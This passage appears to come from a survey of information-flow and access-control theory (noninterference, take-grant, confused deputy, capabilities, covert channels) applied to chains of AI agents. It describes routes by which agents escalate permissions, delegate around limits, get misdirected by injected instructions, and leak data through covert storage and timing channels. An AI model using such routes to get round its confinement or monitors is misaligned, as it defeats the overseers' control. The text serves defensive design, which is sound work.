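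Zhang applies the property mainly to the confused deputy problem. Downloaded code may call a service, and the service may call a protected library, but the downloaded code must not influence the library. A print function in the service breaks this rule if it passes the downloaded data to the library. This rule is close to applying the original purge to a policy with missing arrows, an interpretation that Rushby considered useless. *Unwinding Conditional Noninterference* (2010) had already argued that Goguen and Meseguer's definition can express policies stricter than the intransitive kind.

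The stricter property would also stop the approved summary from reaching Orchard, because the firm's records have no direct arrow to Orchard. A firm therefore needs both definitions and has to decide, for each pair of exemptions, whether to let them combine.

### Unwinding

Nobody can test every possible sequence of actions. An *unwinding theorem* gives conditions on single actions that together guarantee security for all sequences. For each party u, the person doing the proof first says which states of the machine look the same to u. Rushby's theorem for intransitive policies then has three conditions:

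- *Output consistency*: if two states look the same to the party that performs an action, the action gives the same output in both.
- *Local respect*: if a party has no arrow to u, its actions don't change how the state looks to u.
- *Weak step consistency*: if two states look the same to u and to the party that performs an action, they still look the same to u afterwards.

The proof compares a run of the full sequence with a run of the shortened one. An action that ipurge deletes changes nothing for u or for any party that could still influence u through the remaining actions. An action that it keeps has the same effect on their views in both runs, so u can't tell the runs apart at the end. Rushby also checked the proof by computer.

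The third condition is weaker than ordinary step consistency, which is used in the theorem for transitive policies and requires the two states to look the same only to u. Rushby shows the difference with a machine that has the registers u, v and x, all starting at zero. Party U sets register u to 1, party V sets v to 2, party W sets x to the sum of u and v, and party X reads x. The policy lets U and V influence X only through W, and the machine obeys it. When W acts, the new value of x depends on two registers that X can't see, so ordinary step consistency fails, but weak step consistency holds because W can see them.

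The theorem lets a firm check an access matrix by confirming that the policy contains the arrow u → v whenever u may alter an object that v may observe. If it always does, the system is secure, provided that the matrix stays fixed and the reference monitor meets three assumptions. An action's output must depend only on objects that the party taking it may observe, the new value of anything the action changes must depend only on those same objects, and the action may change only objects that the party may alter.

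In the Orchard job, only the sending program should be able to alter anything Orchard observes. If the summariser can also edit a shared folder that Orchard reads, the check finds a missing arrow from the summariser to Orchard.

The classical theory covers only deterministic machines, in which an action always has the same effect in the same state, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Zhang (2012), in *Intransitive Noninterference in Nondeterministic Systems*, extended the theory to machines with random choices. They found that the definition then has to cover groups, because parties that collude by pooling their observations outside the system may learn something that none of them could learn alone. For a class of access control systems with random choices, they proved that a simple check of the permissions is still enough.

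Assuming a fixed policy is another simplification, since delegating or revoking access changes who may influence whom. In *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited*, Eggert and van der Meyden (2016) found two reasonable ways to interpret a changing policy. One gives priority to the flows that arrows permit, and the other to the flows that missing arrows forbid. These interpretations can disagree unless what each party knows about the current policy meets a further condition.

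Verification projects still use this theory. Zhang cites a machine-checked proof by Murray and others that the C code of seL4, a small operating system kernel, enforces a variant of intransitive noninterference. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) defines security for concurrent systems with the same sources and ipurge functions.

### An order that neither intermediary knew

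*On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge* (van der Meyden, 2008) objects that ipurge keeps too much. It describes two High parties, each with its own downgrader: H1 → D1 → Low and H2 → D2 → Low. In both the sequence h1, h2, d1, d2 and the sequence h2, h1, d1, d2, ipurge keeps all four actions for Low in their original order. A system can therefore show Low which High party acted first and still count as secure. But D1 sees only H1's action and D2 sees only H2's, so Low learns an order that its only permitted sources couldn't work out even by combining what they know.

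For example, two consultants might draft messages to the same recipient on separate confidential projects, and a different manager might release each one. If the mail server sorts the messages by when the consultants started them, the recipient learns which project's draft was started first.

Van der Meyden's alternative, *TA-security*, describes the most that each party could have been told. Here α is the sequence so far and a is the next action:

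ta(empty, u) = empty

ta(α·a, u) = (ta(α, u), ta(α, dom(a)), a) if dom(a) → u, and ta(α, u) otherwise.

When a party with an arrow to u acts, u's information grows to include that action and everything the acting party could have known at the time. A system is TA-secure if u observes the same thing after any two sequences that give u the same information. In both sequences above, Low receives "h1 happened" from D1 and then "h2 happened" from D2, so TA-security requires that Low be unable to tell the sequences apart.

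TA-security lets a party pass on things it has never looked at, such as an unopened email attachment. A stricter version, TO-security, lets a party pass on only what it has observed. *A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference* (van der Meyden, 2007) shows that every TO-secure system is TA-secure and every TA-secure system is secure under the ipurge definition, but that neither converse holds. Eggert and colleagues proved that a program can decide TA-security for any finite machine in polynomial time, but that no program can decide TO-security for every finite machine.

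The criticism doesn't affect Rushby's proof method. Van der Meyden (2015) showed that Rushby's unwinding conditions establish TA-security, so anyone who has verified a system with them has proved this stronger property. Van der Meyden also showed that every TA-secure system has a proof of this kind.

### What the intermediary releases

All these definitions restrict the route that data take, but they place very little restriction on what travels along it. Once the sending program acts, anything that happened earlier in the firm's records can affect what Orchard sees. A sending program that emails the entire client file satisfies ipurge security just as well as one that emails the approved summary. Rushby called specifying what the trusted components must do a separate problem. Engelhardt and colleagues describe the benefit of a fixed route as a narrower proof, since reviewers can concentrate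 on the few components along it. For an encryption unit, they would have to show that it encrypts everything it sends, and possibly that it keeps traffic steady so that the pattern of messages reveals nothing.

Some designs for AI agents attach conditions to each release of information. In *MNC* (2026), each message records its purpose, its recipient, and whether anyone may forward, log or store it. The paper gives the example of an agent that knows why somebody is unavailable and a coordinator that needs only a free time. *Agent libOS* (2026) allows each release only once, from one sender to one destination, with one exact text.

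Another approach is to measure and limit how much each agent reveals, but separate limits do not protect the whole chain. Suppose the first agent adds a random number to a confidential figure and passes on the sum. The second agent already has the random number, so it subtracts it and outputs the figure. The sum reveals nothing about the first agent's secret, and the second agent reveals nothing about its own secret. Both agents therefore stay within a limit of zero, even though the chain as a whole reveals the confidential figure.

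Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tried to bound the total. If agent i reveals at most ε_i bits about its own secret and there are N agents in a row, their theorem limits what the final output reveals about all the secrets to

2^(N−1)·ε_1 + 2^(N−2)·ε_2 + … + ε_N.

If each agent has a limit of ε, the formula allows ten agents to reveal up to 1,023ε. Asif and Amiri conclude that leaks by early agents matter most, and report that leakage also grew with the length of the chain in their experiments. But the formula gives zero for the random-number example, so it can hold only when the agents' other inputs are unrelated to one another and to the secrets. In that case the leaks can at most add up, to ε_1 + … + ε_N, because passing a text along can't restore information about an earlier secret. The formula's doubling comes from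 a loose bound. In practice, the danger is that a later agent may hold information that reveals an earlier secret when combined with the text it receives.

### Consent from each owner

So far, a single authority has decided which exemptions exist. But the data in a chain often belongs to several parties, and a downgrader that one party trusts may release another's data. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov, 1997) addresses this with labels that record who owns the data and whom each owner allows to read it.

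Suppose the firm combines figures from Orchard and from its other client, Larch, into one comparison. Its label is

{Orchard: Orchard, firm; Larch: Larch, firm}

Each entry names an owner and the readers that owner permits. Only readers on every owner's list may see the data, so here only the firm may. When a program combines data from two sources, the result carries the entries of both. Any program may remove readers or add another owner's entry, since these changes only narrow access. Widening access is called declassification, and a program can do it only by changing the entry of an owner whose authority it holds.

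Before the comparison can go to Orchard, somebody must add Orchard to Larch's list, which neither Orchard nor the firm can do without Larch's authority. A trusted subject in the Bell-LaPadula model can ignore the star property for everybody's data, whereas a program here can release only one owner's share. Two such programs can still release both owners' data together, but only if both owners have granted the authority to do so.

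The protection depends on how freely owners grant that authority. If Orchard and Larch both let the firm act for them in all matters, the firm's programs can rewrite both entries, and neither client has any say in a particular release. An owner who gives a program standing authority must also trust it to release the right data.

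## Can one predict who will end up with a permission that may be passed on?

An owner who lets a program act on its behalf also needs to know in advance who else could end up with that authority. Most proofs about information flow assume that permissions stay fixed, but the holder of a permission can often pass it on, and each transfer can make further transfers possible. In the Orchard job, the planner might give the summariser access to a record, and the summariser might then start a helper agent and give it the same access.

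### The safety question

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) gave this question a precise form. Its model consists of an access matrix and a list of commands that can change it. A command first tests whether certain rights, such as *read* or *own*, are in certain cells. If they all are, it makes a series of changes, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object.

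Two commands, adapted from their first example, are enough for simple file sharing:

- create(s, f): add the file f and enter *own* in the cell for s and f.
- share(s, u, f): if s has *own* over f, enter *read* in the cell for u and f.

Suppose the planner creates a file of extracts and shares it with the summariser:

| | Extracts |
|---|---|
| **Planner** | own |
| **Summariser** | read |
| **Mailer** | – |

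The mailer can get *read* only if the planner shares the file, because only the owner can share it and no command passes on ownership. Now add a third command:

- pass(s, u, f): if s has *read* over f, enter *read* in the cell for u and f.

The summariser can now give the mailer access without involving the planner.

Harrison and colleagues say that a command *leaks* a right if it adds the right to a cell that didn't already contain it. A starting matrix is *safe* for a right if no sequence of commands can leak that right. A leak isn't always bad, since the planner may share the file on purpose. They therefore suggest removing trusted subjects from the matrix before checking whether it is safe. With the planner removed, nobody can gain access to the extracts through the first two commands, but the summariser can still pass on its access through the third.

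This definition doesn't quite match what most people want to know. Tripunitara and Li point out in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that it covers a right appearing anywhere in the matrix, and that it counts deleting a right and entering it again as a leak. Of the six versions of the question they distinguish, the most useful for the analyst is whether a particular subject can ever get a particular right over a particular object. They proved that no algorithm can answer this version for every system either.

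### Why no algorithm can answer it for every system

The proof by Harrison and colleagues shows that an access matrix can imitate any computer. It uses a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach a given final state. The matrix represents the machine like this:

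- Each cell of the tape is a subject, and each subject has *own* over the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- The symbol in a cell is a right that the subject has over itself.
- The machine's current state is another such right, held by the subject for the cell that the machine is reading.

Each rule of the machine becomes a command. For example, suppose when the machine is in state q and reads X, it writes Y, moves one cell to the left and changes to state p. The matching command tests whether s has *own* over s′ and whether s′ has the rights q and X over itself. If so, it deletes q and X, gives s′ the right Y over itself, and gives s the right p over itself. If the machine moves past the last cell it has used, the command creates a new subject.

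The right that represents the final state appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could decide safety for every system could therefore decide, for every Turing machine, whether it reaches its final state, which is impossible. There is even a fixed set of commands for which no algorithm can decide safety for every starting matrix.

The result doesn't stop anyone from proving that a particular system is safe, as in the file-sharing example. It means that a designer who wants a guaranteed answer every time has to restrict the commands. Researchers have found several restrictions that work and some that don't:

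| Restriction | Result |
|---|---|
| Each command makes only one change | Decidable, in polynomial time for any one set of commands |
| No command creates anything | Decidable, but PSPACE-complete |
| No command deletes or destroys anything | Still undecidable, even with at most two tests per command |
| No command deletes or destroys anything, and each makes at most one test | Decidable |
| No command deletes or destroys anything, every subject and object has a fixed type, and creation between types never runs in a circle | Decidable, but NP-hard |

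*NP-hard* and *PSPACE-complete* problems have no known algorithm that is fast in every case. Harrison and colleagues proved the first two results, but Tripunitara and Li later corrected part of the work on one-change commands. These commands are too limited for most real systems, because even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two changes. Banning creation is more realistic, but the number of possible matrices is still enormous.

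Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* reports the two results on the number of tests. The last row comes from Sandhu's *The typed access matrix model* (1992), which also presents a version that can be analysed in polynomial time because each command is limited to three parameters. A firm could satisfy the rule about types by letting planners create summarisers but never letting summarisers create planners, directly or through other agents.

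### The take-grant model

A designer can also fix the commands in advance and study only those. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes the take-grant model as a response of this kind to the undecidability result. The model is a graph whose nodes are subjects and objects. An arrow from x to y, labelled with rights, shows what x may do to y. Objects can hold rights as well, much as a drawer can hold keys, but only subjects can act. There are four rules:

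- *Take*: if x has *take* over y, x can copy any right that y has over z.
- *Grant*: if x has *grant* over y, x can give y any right that x has over z.
- *Create*: x can create a new node and have any rights over it.
- *Remove*: x can give up any of its rights over y.

Suppose the planner has *grant* over both the summariser and the mailer, because it delegates work to them. Only the mailer has *send* over the firm's mail account. The summariser can still end up with it:

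| Step | Action | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planner creates a folder, with *take* and *grant* over it | The planner can put rights in the folder and take them out |
| 2 | The planner gives the mailer *grant* over the folder | The mailer can put rights in the folder |
| 3 | The mailer gives the folder *send* over the mail account | The folder holds *send* |
| 4 | The planner takes *send* from the folder | The planner can send mail |
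| 5 | The planner gives the summariser *send* | The summariser can send mail |

The first four steps follow one of Snyder's examples. The planner could originally give rights to the mailer but not take any from it, yet with the mailer's cooperation, *send* passed from the mailer to the planner. After the fifth step, the agent that reads strangers' web pages can send mail from the firm's account.

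When every node is a subject, a node x can get a right over y exactly when some node already has that right and a path of *take* and *grant* arrows connects that node to x. The arrows can point either way because cooperating subjects can move rights in both directions. Direction matters if the path goes through an object. For example, two agents can pass rights through a folder if one has *grant* over it and the other has *take*, but not if both have only *take*, because neither can put a right into the folder.

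Bishop calls a largest possible group of subjects connected by these arrows an *island*. Every member of an island can get any right that another member has. An algorithm can therefore find the islands and then look for usable paths between them. Its running time is proportional to the size of the starting graph, even though subjects may create any number of new nodes.

The starting graph contains everything needed for the answer because the rules restrict how rights can spread. Bishop's proof in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* relies on the fact that no rule adds a right over an existing node unless some node already has that right. Rights over the mail account can therefore spread only by copying. A new node starts out connected only to its creator, so creating nodes can't link parts of the graph that weren't already linked. Removing a right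 never helps anyone get one.

The trade-off is that the model can't express many policies. In the more general model, a designer can make a transfer depend on several rights at once. For example, a command could give the summariser access to a record only if the analyst has approved both the record and the agent. No take-grant rule can make that check.

Snyder also defined *theft*, in which a subject gets a right that none of its original holders grants to anyone. This is possible only if the thief, or a subject that can pass rights to the thief, can get *take* over one of those holders. No subject in the example can get *take* over the mailer, so the mailer itself has to grant *send*. Snyder's method for counting the subjects that must act gives two here, the planner and the mailer. The summariser only has to receive the right.

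Landwehr (1981), in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, reports the objection that under the take-grant model, everyone in any real system can get access to everything, because the model assumes that anyone who can pass on a right eventually will. Landwehr thought this might be the right assumption for untrusted users, and it suits language models that read text from strangers. The take-grant model has also had some practical success. Landwehr notes that Jones used an extended version to demonstrate a security flaw in Multics. Bishop's thesis, *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, used other extensions to look for weaknesses in an existing system.

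### The compiler and the billing file

A program can also do harm by using its own permission on behalf of someone who lacks it, without passing the permission on. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, gave the problem its name with a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.
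2. Staff later made the compiler collect statistics on how people used the programming language, in a file called STAT in the same directory.
3. To let the compiler write to STAT, they gave it a licence to write to any file in SYSX.
4. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL.
5. A user who had learned the name of that file gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output.
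6. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system saw the compiler's licence and agreed.
7. The compiler wrote the debugging output over the billing records.

The user never got permission to write to BILL. The access matrix was the same before and after, so an analysis of who could acquire that permission would have found nothing wrong.

Hardy considered having the compiler check the file name, but no simple check would work. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and some were allowed to write to SYSX. Banning the name BILL would have left other sensitive files unprotected. The code for saving the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became unsafe only when somebody gave the compiler the licence.

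Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose whether to use its own authority or the user's. This dealt with the billing file, but some programs needed more than two sources of authority, and others used permissions unrelated to files. The rules for opening a file had also grown complicated, with fourteen "and"s and "or"s the last time Hardy wrote them down.

The underlying problem is *ambient authority*, which a program uses when it makes a request without specifying which of its permissions the request relies on. The compiler had some authority from the user and some from its licence, and the operating system accepted a request if either was sufficient. When the user named the file, the compiler unintentionally supplied the permission to access it.

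A capability both identifies a file and grants authority to use it. Under Hardy's solution, the compiler would hold a capability for STAT and use it only for statistics. The user would supply a capability for the debugging file instead of a name. A user without access to BILL would have no capability for that file, so the attack would fail without any check on file names.

A tool that uses the firm's stored password to open whatever file a language model names works like Tymshare's compiler. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats every agent that acts for a chain of delegators as a potential confused deputy, and would limit the agent to the authority that everyone in the chain has. This limit would have protected the billing records but also stopped the compiler from writing its statistics, because ordinary users had no access to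 the statistics file, STAT. The remedy therefore suits agents that have no duties of their own.

Capabilities also solve less for a language model than for the compiler, whose code determined which capability to use for each output. If an agent has capabilities for both Orchard's folder and Larch's, an injected instruction may cause it to write Orchard's findings in Larch's folder. A firm can prevent this by giving each agent capabilities for only one client, or by having conventional code select the folder.

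### Capabilities and access lists

Capabilities and access control lists can record the same permissions, but a system with access lists has to identify who is making a request and look them up, while a request made with a capability carries the permission itself. Hardy added that capability systems performed very well and were usually smaller than equivalent access-list systems, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. But Hardy gave no measurements and worked for the company behind KeyKOS, a capability-based operating system.

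One of critics' three main objections is that capabilities are hard to revoke. An owner can delete a name from an access list, and that person's next request will fail. But a copied capability gives its new holder the same access as the original, and the owner may not know where all the copies are. Miller and Shapiro answered that the owner can hand out a capability for a forwarder instead of the object. The forwarder is a small program that passes requests on to the object until the owner switches it off, which disables every copy of the capability. The owner has to set this up before granting access, and must use a separate forwarder for each recipient to be able to cut off one without affecting the others.

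Another objection is that capabilities can be harder to review than access lists. An access list shows immediately who may read a record, but finding everyone who holds a capability for it may require searching the whole system. A designer can address this by recording each grant as it is made. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), a system developed at Amazon for running agents, keeps a ledger of every agent, its parent and the grants issued, and deletes an agent's grant when it retires the agent. But neither a ledger nor an access list shows who receives copies of a record.

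The most serious objection concerns confinement, which means keeping an untrusted program from passing data or permissions to others. Some researchers argued that capability systems couldn't enforce the star property, because a low-level program could leave a capability for writing to a public file where a high-level program would find it and use it to write secrets there. Miller and Shapiro replied that this argument covers only the arrangement of permissions and leaves out programs that restrict access. For example, a small intermediary can pass data up to the high-level program while refusing to pass capabilities. A user can confine an untrusted program by starting it with only the capabilities it needs for the job, so that it has no route to an outsider.

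Many systems use both methods. Landwehr gives the example of Multics, which stored access lists with its files and used memory addresses somewhat like capabilities. Hardy thought that adding capabilities to an older design sometimes gave people the disadvantages of both, and that a system should use capabilities throughout.

### Delegation among agents

Agent systems can avoid much of the difficulty by requiring every grant to be no wider than the one it comes from. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that if every delegation obeys this rule and the system checks the grant behind every action, no agent can get a grant wider than the original. The proof follows the chain. If the original grant is g₀ and the later ones are g₁, g₂ and so on, then

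gₙ ≤ … ≤ g₂ ≤ g₁ ≤ g₀.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proves a similar theorem. It assumes that every protected action goes through the monitor, that each grant covers no more than the subtask needs, and that every chain of delegation ends.

These theorems also cover agents that other agents create. Eisenach and colleagues used the proof-checking language Lean to show that a new agent's grant never exceeds its parent's. The exception is that someone may later replace that grant with one limited only by the issuer's authority, not by that of every ancestor. As in the take-grant model, creating agents does no harm by itself if new agents start with only what their creators could give them.

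For a fixed set of agents and objects, an analyst can find out which agent could end up with which permission by starting with the current permissions, applying every delegation rule that can add one, and repeating until nothing changes. With ten agents, a hundred objects and four operations, there are at most 4,000 permissions to add, so the process has to stop. It ignores revocations, which may produce false alarms but can't cause it to miss a permission that an agent could get, provided the rules require only that somebody has certain permissions, never that somebody lacks one.

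This method may never finish if agents can keep creating new agents and objects. *Safety Analysis of the Dynamic-Typed Access Matrix Model* (2000) says the general question is undecidable mainly because of the range of rules that the access matrix can express and the unlimited number of new objects. A firm that lets agents create other agents therefore needs to restrict the rules, for example by adopting the take-grant rules or forbidding circular creation.

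Narrowing has to apply to an agent's combined permissions, not just to each grant separately. Suppose Orchard lets an agent read its records, and the consulting firm lets the same agent post on its public website. Neither grant is wider than the one it came from, but together they let the agent publish Orchard's records, which perhaps neither party intended.

An agent can also get around its limits by sending a request to another agent that has the permission the first one lacks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a variant in which the agent starts a new agent to act for it. If agents can pass on only permissions they have, this variant fails because the new agent lacks the permission too, but requests to existing agents still work.

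*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) looks for these indirect routes by drawing an arrow between two agents if one can write something that the other reads, or if they can exchange messages. An agent's reach then includes the actions of every agent it can influence through a chain of arrows. But the method omits arrows whose estimated risk is below a threshold the firm chooses. Unless that threshold is zero, one agent may still be able to influence another when no chain of arrows connects them.

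A firm can also control the right to delegate separately from the permissions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes "meta-permissions" that govern which permissions an agent may pass on. In the take-grant example, the planner needs to send instructions to the mailer but doesn't need *grant* over it. Without *grant*, the planner couldn't have given the mailer access to the folder, and *send* would have stayed with the mailer.

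None of these restrictions controls what the mailer writes to Orchard. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that when an agent is allowed to send data to a destination that outsiders can observe, a monitor can't prevent leaks there if it ignores both the content and the quantity of what the agent sends.

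## How does information escape through channels that no permission covers?

A monitor that checked every message an agent sends would still miss information that leaves by other routes, such as the size of a bill or the time a job takes. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to close all of these routes at once. A customer runs a service that somebody else wrote and gives it confidential data. The access matrix can keep the service away from the customer's other data. The *confinement problem* is how to stop the service from passing the data it does receive to the service's owner. A leak is harder for the customer to notice than a wrong answer because it usually leaves no evidence.

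The consulting firm would be such a customer if it sent Orchard's records to another company's summarising agent.

### Lampson's list of leaks

Lampson described seven ways for the service to leak:

- It remembers the data and hands it over when its owner next calls.
- It writes the data to a permanent file in its owner's directory.
- It creates a temporary file, which the owner reads before the job ends.
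- It sends a message to one of its owner's programs.
- It encodes the data in the bill.
- It opens and closes a file that its owner is also trying to open.
- It varies how hard it works the machine, while a program of its owner's watches how fast the machine runs.

Ordinary permissions can stop a service from leaking information through a permanent file or a message. The bill is harder to block, because the service's owner needs a copy to collect the money. A service could charge an even number of pence to signal a zero and an odd number to signal a one. Lampson thought that a strict format for bills would cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but not eliminate it.

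The file example relies on a common safety feature. Many systems refuse to let one program write to a file while another is reading it. The service therefore needs only permission to read a file that its owner can write to. If it holds the file open, the owner's attempt to open it fails, which stands for a one. If it leaves the file closed, the attempt succeeds, which stands for a zero. The contents of the file never change. Two more files, here called "sent" and "received", keep the two programs in step:

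1. The service opens or closes the data file to set the bit, then opens "sent".
2. The owner's program notices that "sent" is open, reads the bit from the data file and opens "received".
3. The service notices this and closes "sent".
4. The owner's program closes "received", and the service can start on the next bit.

### Rules for confinement

Lampson starts by requiring that a confined program keep nothing from one call to the next. An agent that saves notes between jobs breaks this requirement, so the firm would have to give it an empty memory for each client.

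The simplest rule that then guarantees confinement is *total isolation*, which forbids the program from calling any other program. This is impractical because even opening a file is a call to the operating system. The looser rule of *transitivity* lets a confined program call another program if the customer trusts that program or if the system confines it too. The customer has to trust the operating system, so the system must close the remaining routes itself. In the file example, it can give the confined program a private copy as soon as somebody else tries to write to the original. The writer then carries on without learning that anyone was reading.

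Two further rules deal with the bill and the load on the machine. *Masking* requires the customer to determine everything the program sends through these channels, and *enforcement* requires the operating system to make the program comply. The customer would calculate the bill in advance from published prices, and the service could turn the job down. The operating system would slow the program down or add pointless disk requests until its load matched what the customer had specified. Lampson accepted that this might be very inefficient, and suggested limiting how fast information could leak as a less wasteful alternative.

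### What counts as covert

Lampson sorted the leaks into three kinds. *Storage* channels use anything the operating system keeps, including file locks, that the service can change and an outsider can read. *Legitimate* channels, such as the bill, have a proper purpose, but the service adds extra information to them. *Covert* channels, such as the load on the machine, are not intended to carry information.

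Later authors used "covert" more broadly. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, a handbook for the US National Computer Security Center, collected five definitions. Kemmerer's 1983 definition covers anything that moves information using things people don't normally regard as data. The US Defense Department's criteria define a covert channel as any channel that lets a program transfer information in violation of the security policy. It is a storage channel if one program changes something stored and another reads it, and a timing channel if one program affects how quickly another gets a response. Lampson had not classed his file lock as a covert channel, but it became a standard example of a covert storage channel.

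In 1990, Tsai proposed defining a channel as covert exactly when the policy forbids the two subjects to communicate. A lock that carries information between them is therefore harmless where the policy already lets data flow in that direction. Gligor added that the concept is not useful in a system with only discretionary permissions, because hidden code there can leak data openly. Where a policy forbids the flow, a covert channel violates noninterference because what the receiver observes depends on what the sender did.

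### Channels in real systems

In about 1976, an engineer on the Multics operating system told his colleague Bob Mullen that timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter. Van Vleck (1990), in *Timing Channels*, recalled that Mullen came back a few days later with two programs. Text typed into the first came out of the second a few seconds later, at the speed of a teletype. The sender signaled by reading some pages of a public file and not others. The receiver then read the same pages and timed each one, because a page already in memory arrived sooner. Even on a busy machine at MIT, noise caused only an occasional wrong letter. Both programs did only what they had permission to do. Van Vleck concluded that any resource a system shares out according to demand is a channel.

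The disk-arm channel, which goes back to work by Marvin Schaefer in the 1970s, uses the order in which a disk serves requests. In Gligor's version, the arm keeps moving in one direction until no requests remain that way, then reverses. The receiver asks for track 55 and waits for the arm to arrive. The secret program then asks for track 57 to send a one, or track 53 to send a zero. Next, the receiver asks for tracks 58 and 52. If 58 comes back first, the arm was moving up and the bit was a one. Gligor lists this among the timing channels, although the receiver needs only the order of the two replies and no clock.

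Other cases have measured or estimated rates:

| Channel | How it carries a bit | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Secret directory, Secure Xenix | The system refuses to delete a directory that isn't empty | 0.512 |
| Processor scheduling, workstations of about 1993 | The sender uses more or less of its turn on the processor | 5–300 |
| Table of open files, Secure Xenix | The sender fills the last free slot or leaves it | 47.63 |
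| Process numbers, most systems | The sender starts a program or doesn't, and the receiver checks whether the next two numbers are consecutive | 10–500 |
| Shared memory bus, several processors | The sender floods the bus with requests or stays quiet | 1,000 or more |

The first four rows come from Gligor and the last from Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*. Virtual machines, simulated computers that share one real computer, have the same weakness. *Communication Between Virtual Machines Using the CPU* (Bishop, 1999) traced a report of a scheduling channel in IBM's KVM/370 to 1977. The only fix listed was for the machines to share nothing.

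Digital, the maker of VAX computers, tried to slow the bus channel by taking away accurate clocks. Its security kernel delivered the time and all outside events at irregular ticks, 20 milliseconds apart on average. This technique, called *fuzzy time*, limited the receiver to about 50 signals a second, down from 1,000. The developers reported a leak of less than ten bits per second, based on the fastest attack they had written. Gray pointed out that such a test gives only a minimum for the channel's capacity, because a cleverer attacker might do better. Trostle (1993) modelled a fuzzy-time system with the same average interval and predicted a covert channel of roughly 50 bits per second.

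### How fast is too fast?

A channel that carries one bit every 20 milliseconds carries 50 bits per second, so it can leak a 256-bit encryption key in about 5 seconds.

Errors slow the leak without stopping it. If each bit has a probability p of arriving wrong, independently of the others, and the channel carries r bits per second, its capacity is

C = r × (1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

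The capacity is the highest rate at which a well-chosen code can send the message with an error rate as low as the sender likes. With 10 per cent errors, H(0.1) is about 0.469, so C = 50 × (1 − 0.469), or about 27 bits per second. Sending the key now takes about 10 seconds.

*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the Defense Department's criteria, classifies a rate above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. Rates under 1 bit per second are acceptable in most settings, but the system should be able to record the use of any channel faster than 0.1 bits per second. These limits were a compromise because slowing a channel often slows the system for all users.

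At 1 bit per second, a 256-bit key leaks in just over four minutes. Gligor argued that the limit on a channel's rate should depend on what the system protects. A channel of 10,000 bits per second might be acceptable for a set of 10,000 satellite images, since it would take an hour to leak 18 of them. But a 64-bit key that stays in use for eight hours would leak in under 11 minutes at only 0.1 bits per second. Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second for that system, so the key would expire before it had fully leaked.

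Logging suspicious use is of limited help. A program can encrypt the data before leaking it, so the log wouldn't show what got out. Many timing channels, such as those that use the processor, consist of normal activity, so keeping a useful log of them is impractical.

### Searching for channels

Kemmerer's *shared resource matrix* is a systematic way to look for covert channels. It has a row for each operation that programs can request and a column for each shared thing those operations affect. An R means that the operation reveals something about the shared thing, and an M means that the operation modifies it. Suppose the firm's planner works at Confidential and a separate researcher agent works at Public, both on the same runtime:

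| Operation | Model calls left this month | Usage report | Next agent number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call a hosted model | R, M | – | – |
| Update the usage report | R | M | – |
| View the usage report | (R) | R | – |
| Start a helper agent | – | – | R, M |

The R in brackets comes from a second pass. The report depends on the number of calls left, so anyone who views the report also reads that number indirectly. The analyst repeats this step until it adds nothing new, then examines each column that contains both an R and an M. A column is harmless if the policy already allows the flow, if the sender and receiver are the same, or if the receiver can't learn anything useful. Otherwise it is a potential channel, and somebody has to work out whether the programs could use it.

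Here the planner can signal to the researcher by using up model calls or starting helpers. Separate monthly allowances and reports would remove the first channel, and random agent numbers would almost eliminate the second.

The search can miss channels if the description of the system is incomplete. Gligor compared a matrix based on the Xenix manuals with an automated analysis of the program code. For one of the three variables examined, the manuals omitted about half of the relevant operations. Analysing the code of the whole system by hand took two programmer-years. For timing channels, Gligor found the matrix no better than checking the operations one by one.

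### Removing what the programs share

Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, rejected the idea that a covert channel is acceptable if it is slow. They doubted that many security officers care how quickly a secret gets out rather than whether it does. In one of their examples, a channel delivers one bit every 17 minutes, and a quarter of the bits are wrong. Someone can still be 99 per cent sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question after about five hours if the answer is sent repeatedly.

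Their remedy was to stop sharing resources according to demand. Under *static* allocation, each security level gets fixed turns on the processor, which stands idle if nobody at that level has work. Under *delayed* allocation, a higher level may borrow unused time from a lower one, but the lower level waits equally long for time whether or not any has been borrowed. Under *manual* allocation, people adjust the shares using information that no untrusted program can influence, such as the number of users logged in at each level.

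Sharing by demand gets the most work out of a machine, so the objection to replacing it is lost performance. Proctor and Neumann conceded that the alternatives can be hopelessly inefficient for some resources. They concluded that a processor serving several security levels would be either impractical or insecure. They proposed giving each level its own processors and concentrating research on disks and network connections that several levels could share safely.

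A firm can follow this advice by running its own Confidential and Public agents on separate machines. It has less control over a hosted model, because the host decides how to divide its processors among customers.

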